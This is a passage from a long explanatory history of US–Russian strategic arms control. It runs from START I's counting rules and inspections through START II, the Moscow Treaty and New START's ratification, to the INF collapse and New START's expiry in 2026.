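In practice, the last three limits applied only to the Soviet Union. The United States had no heavy ICBMs and, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, chose not to deploy mobile ones after the signing. It was already below the throw-weight cap, while the Soviet Union had to cut its throw-weight by 46 percent.

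The two governments agreed on a warhead count for each existing type of missile, and neither could test or deploy a missile with more. A new type would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had released, or simulated releasing, in any flight test. Because a country could test a powerful missile with only a few warheads and add more later, the treaty also set a minimum count for most new types, equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. A missile that could lift 2,500 kilograms and had flown with 150-kilogram reentry vehicles would count as carrying at least six (0.4 × 2,500 / 150 = 6.7, rounded down), even if it had never flown with more than three.

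Each country could also remove up to 1,250 warheads in total from some existing missiles and count those missiles as carrying fewer warheads. If it took more than two off a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. This would slow any attempt to put stored warheads back, known as upload. But neither country had to destroy the warheads it removed.

### How 9,000 warheads could count as 6,000

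The rule for bombers was much looser. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, and this discount applied to the first 150 such bombers. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Suppose the United States had 1,100 missiles with an average of four warheads, 150 cruise missile bombers and 100 other bombers with 16 bombs each:

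| | Delivery vehicles | Counted warheads | Warheads they could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 1,100 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Bombers with cruise missiles | 150 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Bombers with bombs only | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,350 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

This force would have been legal even though it had 50 percent more warheads than the ceiling. The Soviet Union could count 180 bombers as carrying eight warheads each and load them with 16, but its planners did not expect to build enough cruise missiles to use the whole allowance. An internal Soviet analysis cited in *Negotiating Primacy* estimated that under the treaty the United States could deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

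The United States argued for the discount on the grounds that bombers are too slow for a surprise attack. But it was developing a stealth bomber that radar would struggle to detect, which weakened the argument. The discount also favored the side with the larger bomber force. Soviet negotiators had at first wanted to count each bomber by the number of cruise missiles it could hold.

Discounts this large make it hard to say how far the treaty cut either arsenal. Each side had 10,000 to 12,000 warheads in 1991, according to NTI, so a ceiling of 6,000 looked like a cut of 40 to 50 percent. The FAS chronology puts the actual reduction at 25 to 35 percent. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* puts it at 15 percent for the United States and 25 percent for the Soviet Union.

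### Inspections, notices and telemetry

START I extended the on-site inspections of the INF Treaty to weapons that both sides were keeping. FAS's *START* (1991), an American summary of the terms, lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition. In a reentry vehicle inspection, inspectors could check that a deployed missile held no more warheads than declared for its type. In other inspections, they compared the weapons at a base with the declared inventory, watched the destruction of weapons, or looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles.

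Mobile ICBMs were subject to extra rules because they are easy to hide. Each had its own identification mark. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in groups of no more than ten, inside areas of five square kilometers or less, though they could leave for exercises or in a crisis. American inspectors monitored the factory gates at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Promontory, Utah. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to move the mobile launchers and bombers at chosen bases into the open, where satellites could see them.

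The two countries exchanged full lists of their weapons and where they kept them. They reported changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had to acknowledge each notice within an hour.

START I's telemetry rules settled the dispute over encryption that SALT II had left open. Each country had to broadcast all the data from every missile test without encryption, then hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them. Each could exempt up to eleven tests a year. Either government could now complain about missing data without revealing what its listening posts could pick up.

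### The Soviet Union breaks up

Within weeks of the signing, a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The most urgent worry was the thousands of short-range, or tactical, weapons, which START I did not cover. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar cuts, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

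Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls these initiatives "reciprocal unilateral commitments". They were not legally binding, and neither side could verify what the other did, so nobody outside Russia could be sure how many tactical weapons it had destroyed. But Gorbachev replied in eight days, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate, and the American withdrawal included the sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles that Moscow had failed to limit in the talks.

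When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic weapons were in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, all four joined the United States as parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and their leaders pledged in letters to Bush to eliminate all strategic weapons on their soil within seven years.

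The US Senate approved START I on 1 October 1992 by 93 votes to 6, according to The Reagan Vision's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (Start I)*. Russia's parliament approved it in November but refused to bring it into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine was the hardest to persuade. Its parliament approved START I in November 1993, but with reservations that cast doubt on whether it would give up its weapons. In January 1994 Ukraine's president agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, financial help and security assurances, and parliament withdrew its main objections in February. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994.

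The United States helped pay for all this. In late 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, in a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid for work that the new governments, which had other needs to meet, could not afford. The last missiles left Belarus in November 1996, and on 5 December 2001 the United States and Russia announced that they had met START I's final limits.

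### START II and the missiles Russia was to give up

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, before START I had taken effect. It would have cut deployed warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 on each side by 2003, of which only 1,700 to 1,750 could be on submarines. It would also have closed the largest loophole in START I by counting all the weapons each bomber was equipped to carry.

START II's most ambitious provision banned MIRVed ICBMs, the missiles that give an attacker the most to gain by striking first. Russia would have had to destroy every SS-18. Submarine-launched missiles could still carry several warheads, on the reasoning that an enemy could not easily find and destroy them.

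The ban on MIRVed ICBMs hurt Russia's force more than the American one, because these missiles were the core of Russia's force, while the United States had most of its missile warheads on submarines. A country could meet the limits by removing warheads, but in most cases no more than four from each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, so the United States could remove two and keep the missile. Removing four from an SS-18 would still leave six, so Russia would have to destroy it. By one Russian calculation, the United States could keep 2,000 of the warheads it removed ready to put back on missiles.

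Russia would also have had to build new missiles just to reach the ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* explains that without MIRVed ICBMs, and with older weapons wearing out, the Russian force could fall to about 1,500 warheads. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defense committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, estimated that Russia would need another 500 to 700 single-warhead missiles to reach the ceiling and that they would cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

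Yeltsin's officials replied that Russia's forces would shrink with or without the treaty. The question was whether American forces would shrink too. If Russia rejected START II, the legislator Vladimir Lukin said, the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become "a second-rate nuclear power". Opponents wanted either to keep the SS-18s in service longer, although the factory that had built them was now in Ukraine, or to put three warheads on Russia's new single-warhead missile. The second idea was practical, and Russia later deployed a MIRVed missile based on that design, but it would still have left the United States free to stay at START I levels. The treaty's supporters therefore had the better argument as long as Russia was poor and the ABM Treaty held.

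### The Duma's delay

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. Yeltsin had submitted it to the Duma in 1995, but deputies kept putting it off. Some disliked its terms, and others wanted guaranteed funding for nuclear forces or resented NATO's plans to admit Eastern European countries. Many were not interested, and fewer than 50 attended a briefing by the foreign and defense ministers in June 1998. The Duma canceled one debate after American and British air strikes on Iraq that December, and another when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999.

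The objection most closely tied to the treaty itself concerned missile defense. The United States was considering a national defense while the treaty would require Russia to give up the missiles best able to overwhelm one. The Communist politician Yuri Maslyukov warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, in which case even a limited defense could put its ability to retaliate in doubt.

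In September 1997 the two governments tried to meet these objections. They signed a protocol that moved the deadline for START II's cuts to the end of 2007, by which time many of the Russian missiles would have worn out anyway. They also signed agreements on the ABM Treaty. One recognized Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as successors to the Soviet Union under it, and others distinguished the strategic defenses it limited from defenses against shorter-range missiles.

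Elections in December 1999 weakened the Communists, who called START II "capitulation to the US", according to Womack (2000) in *Putin will come to Britain bearing gift of nuclear arms treaty*. Vladimir Putin, the new president, pressed for ratification. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, and the upper house approved it on 19 April by 122 to 15.

Russia's ratification law, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000), attached conditions to the approval. Article 2 allowed Russia to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Article 9 barred Russia from bringing START II into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the ABM agreements signed with it.

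Those ABM agreements had little chance in the Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, thought the ABM Treaty obstructed American missile defense and had lapsed with the Soviet Union. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reports that President Clinton held back the 1997 agreements largely because Helms had indicated they would be rejected. On 26 April Helms announced that his committee would consider no arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections, according to the Acronym Institute. Cirincione (2000), an arms control analyst, saw no solution, because any missile defense deal that satisfied the Senate would be unacceptable to Moscow.

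The effort to win over the Duma thus gave the Senate a second chance to block a treaty it had already approved. Clinton left office without submitting the agreements to the Senate. In June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II.

### START III and the warheads in storage

At a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin had also agreed on the outline of a third treaty. START III would have cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to 2,000–2,500, which would have spared Russia from building hundreds of missiles to keep up with the United States. It would have been the first of these treaties to deal with warheads themselves, including those in storage. The presidents wanted both countries to exchange information about their stocks and destroy strategic warheads, so that neither could quickly put them back on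 missiles.

This would have been much harder to verify than anything in START I. A warhead is small enough to move in a truck and hard to identify by satellite, and an inspector who examined one closely might learn how it worked. The negotiators never had to solve this problem, because the United States would not open formal negotiations until START II was in force, and the two sides held only preliminary discussions. In 2000 Putin proposed a limit of 1,500 warheads, but American officials kept to the Helsinki range.

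Total stockpiles nevertheless fell by more than half between 1986 and 2000. The American figures below come from the government's later declassified count, and the Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates. Both sets include tactical weapons but leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which Russia had thousands.

| Warheads in the stockpile | 1986 | 1991 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
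| United States | 23,300 | 19,000 | 10,600 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | about 40,000 | about 29,000 | about 12,000 |

The American stockpile had already dropped to about 11,500 by 1993, the year before START I took effect.

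## From the ABM withdrawal to New START, 2001–2010

Russia had made START II conditional on the ABM Treaty, which President George W. Bush wanted to leave when he took office in January 2001. By June 2002 the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty and Russia had abandoned START II. The two countries signed a much looser agreement, the Moscow Treaty, that year. New START followed in 2010 with its own detailed counting rules and inspections, though President Obama had to promise a great deal to win Senate approval.

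### The case for leaving, and against

Reagan's lawyers had argued that the ABM Treaty allowed the tests his administration wanted, but Bush's officials openly acknowledged that their plans conflicted with it. Burr describes tests that would have used radars not designed for missile defense, a use that Article VI of the treaty restricted. The Pentagon also planned five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. The treaty allowed interceptors at a test range, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the Fort Greely interceptors in an emergency.

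On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. In the diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited two reasons. The first was that the Soviet Union no longer existed and relations with Russia were now "cooperative rather than adversarial". The second was that other states and groups were seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and some of the states were developing long-range missiles. The administration was most concerned about Iraq and North Korea. Bush said that the terrorist attacks of 11 September had shown where the greatest threats now came from.

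But the hijackers had used airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, argued that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles. He also called the technologies the treaty prohibited "mere concepts that are years away" (Boese, 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). In 2002 the Pentagon had only one system tested against long-range missiles, and President Clinton had started it.

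Reed's argument about timing was strong, but it only justified delaying withdrawal. Any defense of the whole country would eventually have broken the treaty, so the alternative to leaving was to amend it. Putin told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been prepared to be flexible about amendments but that "nothing specific was given to us", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*. Washington had instead proposed that both countries withdraw together, and Moscow had refused. An amendment might have allowed the Alaskan interceptors, but it is harder to imagine one that would have satisfied Bush, who also wanted to develop defenses at sea, in the air and in space.

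McNamara's older argument for the treaty was that defenses prompt the other side to build more offensive weapons. Putin's first response gave little sign of such a reaction. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, issued the same day, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defenses. He asked for a binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. His defense minister later called the American defenses "virtual". Even if Russia saw no threat in five silos, it may have seen one in later deployments, and it went on to develop weapons meant to evade American defenses.

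Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he could not leave a treaty without the consent of Congress. The Constitution specifies how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2002 without settling the question.

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. Boese (2002) points out in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that this was mostly symbolic, since the treaty had never entered into force. But it ended any prospect of the treaty's ban on MIRVed ICBMs taking effect. George H. W. Bush had called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons" in 1992, but a State Department spokesman now said that George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Without the ban, Russia could keep its old SS-18s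 in service, which was much cheaper than building hundreds of single-warhead missiles.

### The Moscow Treaty

Bush had already announced on 13 November 2001, with Putin beside him, that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He thought a handshake was enough, but offered to "write it down on a piece of paper".

Putin wanted a legally binding treaty with START's counting rules, and he wanted both sides to destroy the missiles and warheads they withdrew. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* describes a dispute in Washington over whether the agreement should be binding. Pentagon officials opposed a binding agreement because they wanted to be able to increase American forces again. Secretary of State Colin Powell favored one because it would help Putin answer his critics at home. Two leading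 senators, the Democrat Joseph Biden and the Republican Jesse Helms, insisted that the Senate vote on whatever Bush signed. The treaty signed in Moscow on 24 May 2002 was legally binding, as Putin wanted, but its terms were those the United States preferred.

The treaty's only limit was 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads for each country by 31 December 2012. It did not define a strategic warhead, so each government could use its own definition. Under START's counting rules, the United States would have had nearly 4,000. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons but keeping their missile tubes. With 24 tubes each and eight warheads per missile, those submarines alone would have counted as 768 warheads under START. The United States counted none of these, and also left out two other submarines that would be in overhaul at any given time.

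The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* notes that the treaty set no interim limits and was due to expire on the day its limit took effect. A country could therefore have 5,000 warheads in 2011 and 5,000 again in 2013 without breaking it. Either side could also leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, so the limit never took effect.

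The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. START I's inspections continued until 2009, but they checked only whether a missile carried more warheads than the number assigned to its type. If the United States took five warheads off a missile that counted as carrying eight, an inspector might not be able to confirm that only three were left. The two governments agreed to keep discussing verification after the signing, but did not do so until 2006.

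Cortino's *Negotiating Stability* (2025), which draws on interviews with people connected to the talks, calls the treaty "something of a consolation prize" for Russia after the ABM withdrawal. Analysts expected Russia's forces to shrink for lack of money, perhaps to between about 1,600 and 2,100 warheads, so Russia gained from a treaty that committed Bush's successors to shrinking American forces too. The negotiation also showed Putin's critics that Washington still treated Russia as an equal. But both sides had chosen their numbers before they negotiated, so the treaty did little more than formalize their plans.

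The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty on 6 March 2003 by 95 votes to none. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, but even its critics preferred it to no treaty.

### What New START counted

START I's inspections ended when it expired on 5 December 2009. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress the following June that without a new treaty the United States would have neither limits on Russian forces nor "insight into what they're doing". By then Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed New START in Prague, on 8 April 2010, after nearly a year of negotiations. They gave each country seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet three limits:

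- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not

Each missile now counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, while each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The 1,550-warhead ceiling was about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's 2,200, but much of that cut came from the bomber rule. The table shows both counts for the force that the Congressional Research Service expected the United States to keep under the Moscow Treaty, using its lower estimates for missile warheads.

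| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads as the US counted them under the Moscow Treaty | Warheads under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| SLBMs | 288 | 1,056 | 1,056 |
| Heavy bombers | 77 | 694 | 77 |
| Total | 815 | 2,200 | 1,583 |
| New START limit | 700 | – | 1,550 |

To meet the new limits, the United States would have had to cut only 33 warheads from this force but 115 missiles and bombers, so the limit on delivery systems was the more demanding one for it. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, explain that the limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers for a quick breakout.

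### How an inspection worked

Inspectors started from a database in which each country had to list the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. Each country then had to update the list regularly and report changes as they happened. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which let the other side follow it from the factory through its deployments to its destruction. START I had required such identifiers only on mobile ICBMs.

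Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to check the list. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places that held only undeployed ones, such as storage depots. A Type One visit to an ICBM base went as follows:

1. The inspectors gave short notice, flew to an agreed airport and then named the base they wanted to see.
2. The host stopped moving missiles and launchers out of the base and took the inspectors there.
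3. Officers at the base told them how many missiles were deployed there and how many warheads each one carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host exposed its front end. Covers over the warheads hid their design.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number they had just heard. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

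According to Liang and Kimball, New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count a missile's warheads directly. This method was better at exposing large violations than small ones. If one country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the other checked one missile at random on each of its ten Type One inspections, the inspectors would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one missile in 30 was overloaded, the chance would be 29 percent. But a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance, and a government planning to add hundreds would face a high risk of exposure.

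### What it left out

New START did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could take a warhead off a missile and store it to be reloaded later. The treaty also did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which American critics said Russia had a ten-to-one advantage.

The treaty also barely restricted missile defense. It barred both sides from converting ICBM or submarine launchers to fire interceptors, which the United States had no plans to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia had to settle for a preamble that recognized an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons and said that "current" defenses did not undermine either side's offensive forces. The word "current" left Russia free to argue later that larger defenses had changed the situation, but it did not bar the United States from building them.

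### The Senate fight of 2010

Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve New START. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 on 16 September 2010 (Woolf, 2011, *The New START Treaty*), but its chairman, Kerry, had already postponed a vote once in the face of Republican opposition.

Some senators read the treaty's preamble as a promise to restrain missile defense. Obama answered in a letter on 18 December that the treaty placed no limits on missile defense and that work on a system in Europe was going ahead. Others objected to Obama himself because he had called for a world without nuclear weapons. Senator Jeff Sessions said that a president who believed in that could not be an effective negotiator.

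Most of the bargaining was about money. Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, a longtime opponent of arms control who wanted a long-term plan to modernize American warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he raised this to about $85 billion. Kyl opposed the treaty anyway. The administration then won over another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and collected endorsements from Republican former secretaries of state and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

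The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, only six more than the two-thirds it needed. Kyl voted no. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in January 2011, and it took effect on 5 February.

### Why approval cost more

Senators had approved the Moscow Treaty unanimously eight years earlier, although it had a similar purpose to New START and much weaker verification. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that the difference in Senate support depended largely on who was president. They test this with a mathematical model and two pairs of treaties, each pair made up of one signed by a Republican and one by a Democrat.

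In the model, a politician's satisfaction is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). Here *m* is the share of its resources the country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a high *g*. Suppose the country spends 5 percent and its rival 4 percent, and a treaty would cut these to 4 and 2 percent. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 4 percent.

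| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 0.25) | 1.089 | 1.127 | 1.085 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.16) | 1.039 | 1.067 | 1.040 |

A hawkish president benefits from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can take his signature as a sign that he trusts the rival. A dovish president does slightly better with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, so senators can't infer from his signature whether he trusts the rival. They look to a colleague who specializes in defense and knows as much as the president does. Such specialists tend to be hawkish, and they can demand extra military spending in return for their support. In the model, a specialist's endorsement is still informative when everyone knows that the president agreed to extra spending to get it, because the specialist would have asked for more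 if the treaty were dangerous.

The four cases broadly fit. Nixon agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber when he needed the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT I, but Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" such things anyway. Bush had to offer almost nothing for the Moscow Treaty. Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on military matters, who asked for real increases of 4 to 5 percent in the defense budget. Carter had requested 3 percent but announced about 4 on 12 December 1979. Kreps and colleagues think Senate approval of SALT II was within reach until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later.

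The model fits the details of 2010 less well. It assumes that senators can judge from the price whether a treaty is safe, but few could have known whether $85 billion was the price of a good treaty or a bad one. Kyl also got most of what he asked for and still opposed the treaty, perhaps because he wanted to deny Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues accept that partisanship and genuine hawkishness are almost impossible to tell apart. Other things had also changed since the Moscow Treaty. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine, whereas the Moscow Treaty had relied on an old one.

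In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments that gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compared public responses. They found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home to seek reconciliation with an enemy. This supports the general idea, but public opinion probably did not decide the vote on New START. In a Pew survey that December, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it.

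A president's party can be only part of the explanation, because Democrats once won Republican votes much more easily. In 1963, 76 percent of the Republican senators who voted supported President Kennedy's treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1999 only 7 percent supported President Clinton's ban on all tests, and in 2010, 32 percent supported New START. The parties had moved further apart, which in the model means that a Democrat must concede more to win ratification, because the senators he needs are more hawkish and gain more from defeating him. No Republican president has sent the Senate a strategic arms treaty since 2002, so it is unclear how much of the old advantage a hawk would still have.

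## How the remaining treaties ended, 2014–2026

After New START took effect in February 2011, it and the 1987 INF Treaty were the only two treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear missiles. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States left it in August 2019, five years after first publicly accusing Russia of violating it. New START expired in February 2026, and ten months later the two governments had not begun talks on a successor.

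### The 9M729

The INF dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which US intelligence agencies think Russia began developing in secret by the mid-2000s. The treaty let a country test missiles of banned range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy them only on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 press briefing, describes how Russia used this exception. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly to a banned range.

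The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American analysts had to establish from a distance that both kinds of test involved the same missile, which took years. The tests began in 2008, but the Obama administration did not tell Congress about its concerns until late 2011 or raise them with Moscow until May 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. It publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet in 2010 to protect New START in the Senate. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, said that Russia had every right to develop sea- and air-launched missiles of this range, and that only later tests showed this one was for use on land.

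Russian officials denied any violation and kept asking for more details. Coats thought they wanted to learn how the United States had detected the tests. The risk of revealing such methods had also discouraged American complaints about telemetry under SALT II. Russian officials did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that a maximum-range flight in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometers. This did not answer the American charge, which rested on earlier flights from a fixed launcher.

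Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, because an American missile defense site in Romania used the Mk-41 launcher, which on warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. After the treaty ended, the US Army built Typhon, a ground launcher that uses a version of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). This gave the Russian complaint some substance, but it doesn't show that the United States had prepared the launcher in Romania to fire Tomahawks.

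In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In return, the Americans would have to demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it, and that Russia had to destroy it. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China, which had never joined the treaty and was expanding its own force of the kind of missiles it banned. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

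Russia had been unhappy with the treaty for years. In 2007 its defense minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Moscow also proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. Washington supported the idea, but no other country joined. Coats thought Russia chose to cheat because leaving openly would have freed the United States to build missiles too.

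In 2019, after the American withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy the banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia abandoned the promise on 4 August 2025, citing the arrival of Typhon in the Philippines and Australia, and began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine later that month. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine has an interest in making that claim, but Reuters also examined photographs of debris marked "9M729" from a village over 600 kilometers from Russian territory. Unless Russia had extended the missile's range since 2018, Ryabkov's figure was false.

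### New START without inspectors

New START was due to expire in February 2021 but could be extended once, by up to five years. The first Trump administration turned to it seriously only in 2020, according to *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's research center CISAC. Its negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, insisted that China take part. At talks in Vienna that June he put Chinese flags in front of empty seats, a gesture Beijing called "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing". He also sought a one-year freeze on all American and Russian warheads, including those in storage. Moscow agreed to the freeze but refused any verification. President Biden took office two weeks before the deadline and agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years.

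Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that any future talks would have to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, telemetry and most notifications, and the United States did the same in response.

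Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and they seem to have largely done so. The State Department reported that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits but "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the estimate came from national technical means. Without inspectors, American intelligence could evidently still rule out a large violation but could no longer determine whether a small one had occurred.

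### The offer Washington did not answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired. He did not offer to restore inspections. Speaking to a reporter, Trump welcomed the offer as "a good idea", but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." On 5 February, the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

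That day the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing the limits for another six months while they began new talks. Neither president had approved the idea. Liang reported at the time that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. American officials later denied any informal agreement (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

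On this evidence, the two governments discussed an understanding but did not reach one. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States made no such promise. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said on 6 February that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it.

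### Has either side added warheads?

The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add to the missiles and bombers it already has.

| Extra warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

Crews could load bombers fastest, within days or weeks. New START had counted each bomber as one warhead, so both sides could do this even while the treaty was in force. Adding warheads to the American submarines would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port. Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START and later became a leading critic of letting the limits lapse, warned that Russia could "sprint away from us" because it had never stopped deploying missiles with several warheads.

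According to DeCamp, there was no sign by late September 2026 that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged in July that Washington had not announced an increase. But he complained that Washington had said it was ready to draw on its reserve warheads and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. Congress has provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine missile tubes that the Navy disabled to comply with New START.

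Satellites cannot count warheads, so the absence of visible change is weaker evidence about warheads than about launchers. Inspectors last counted warheads in 2020.

### From Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen

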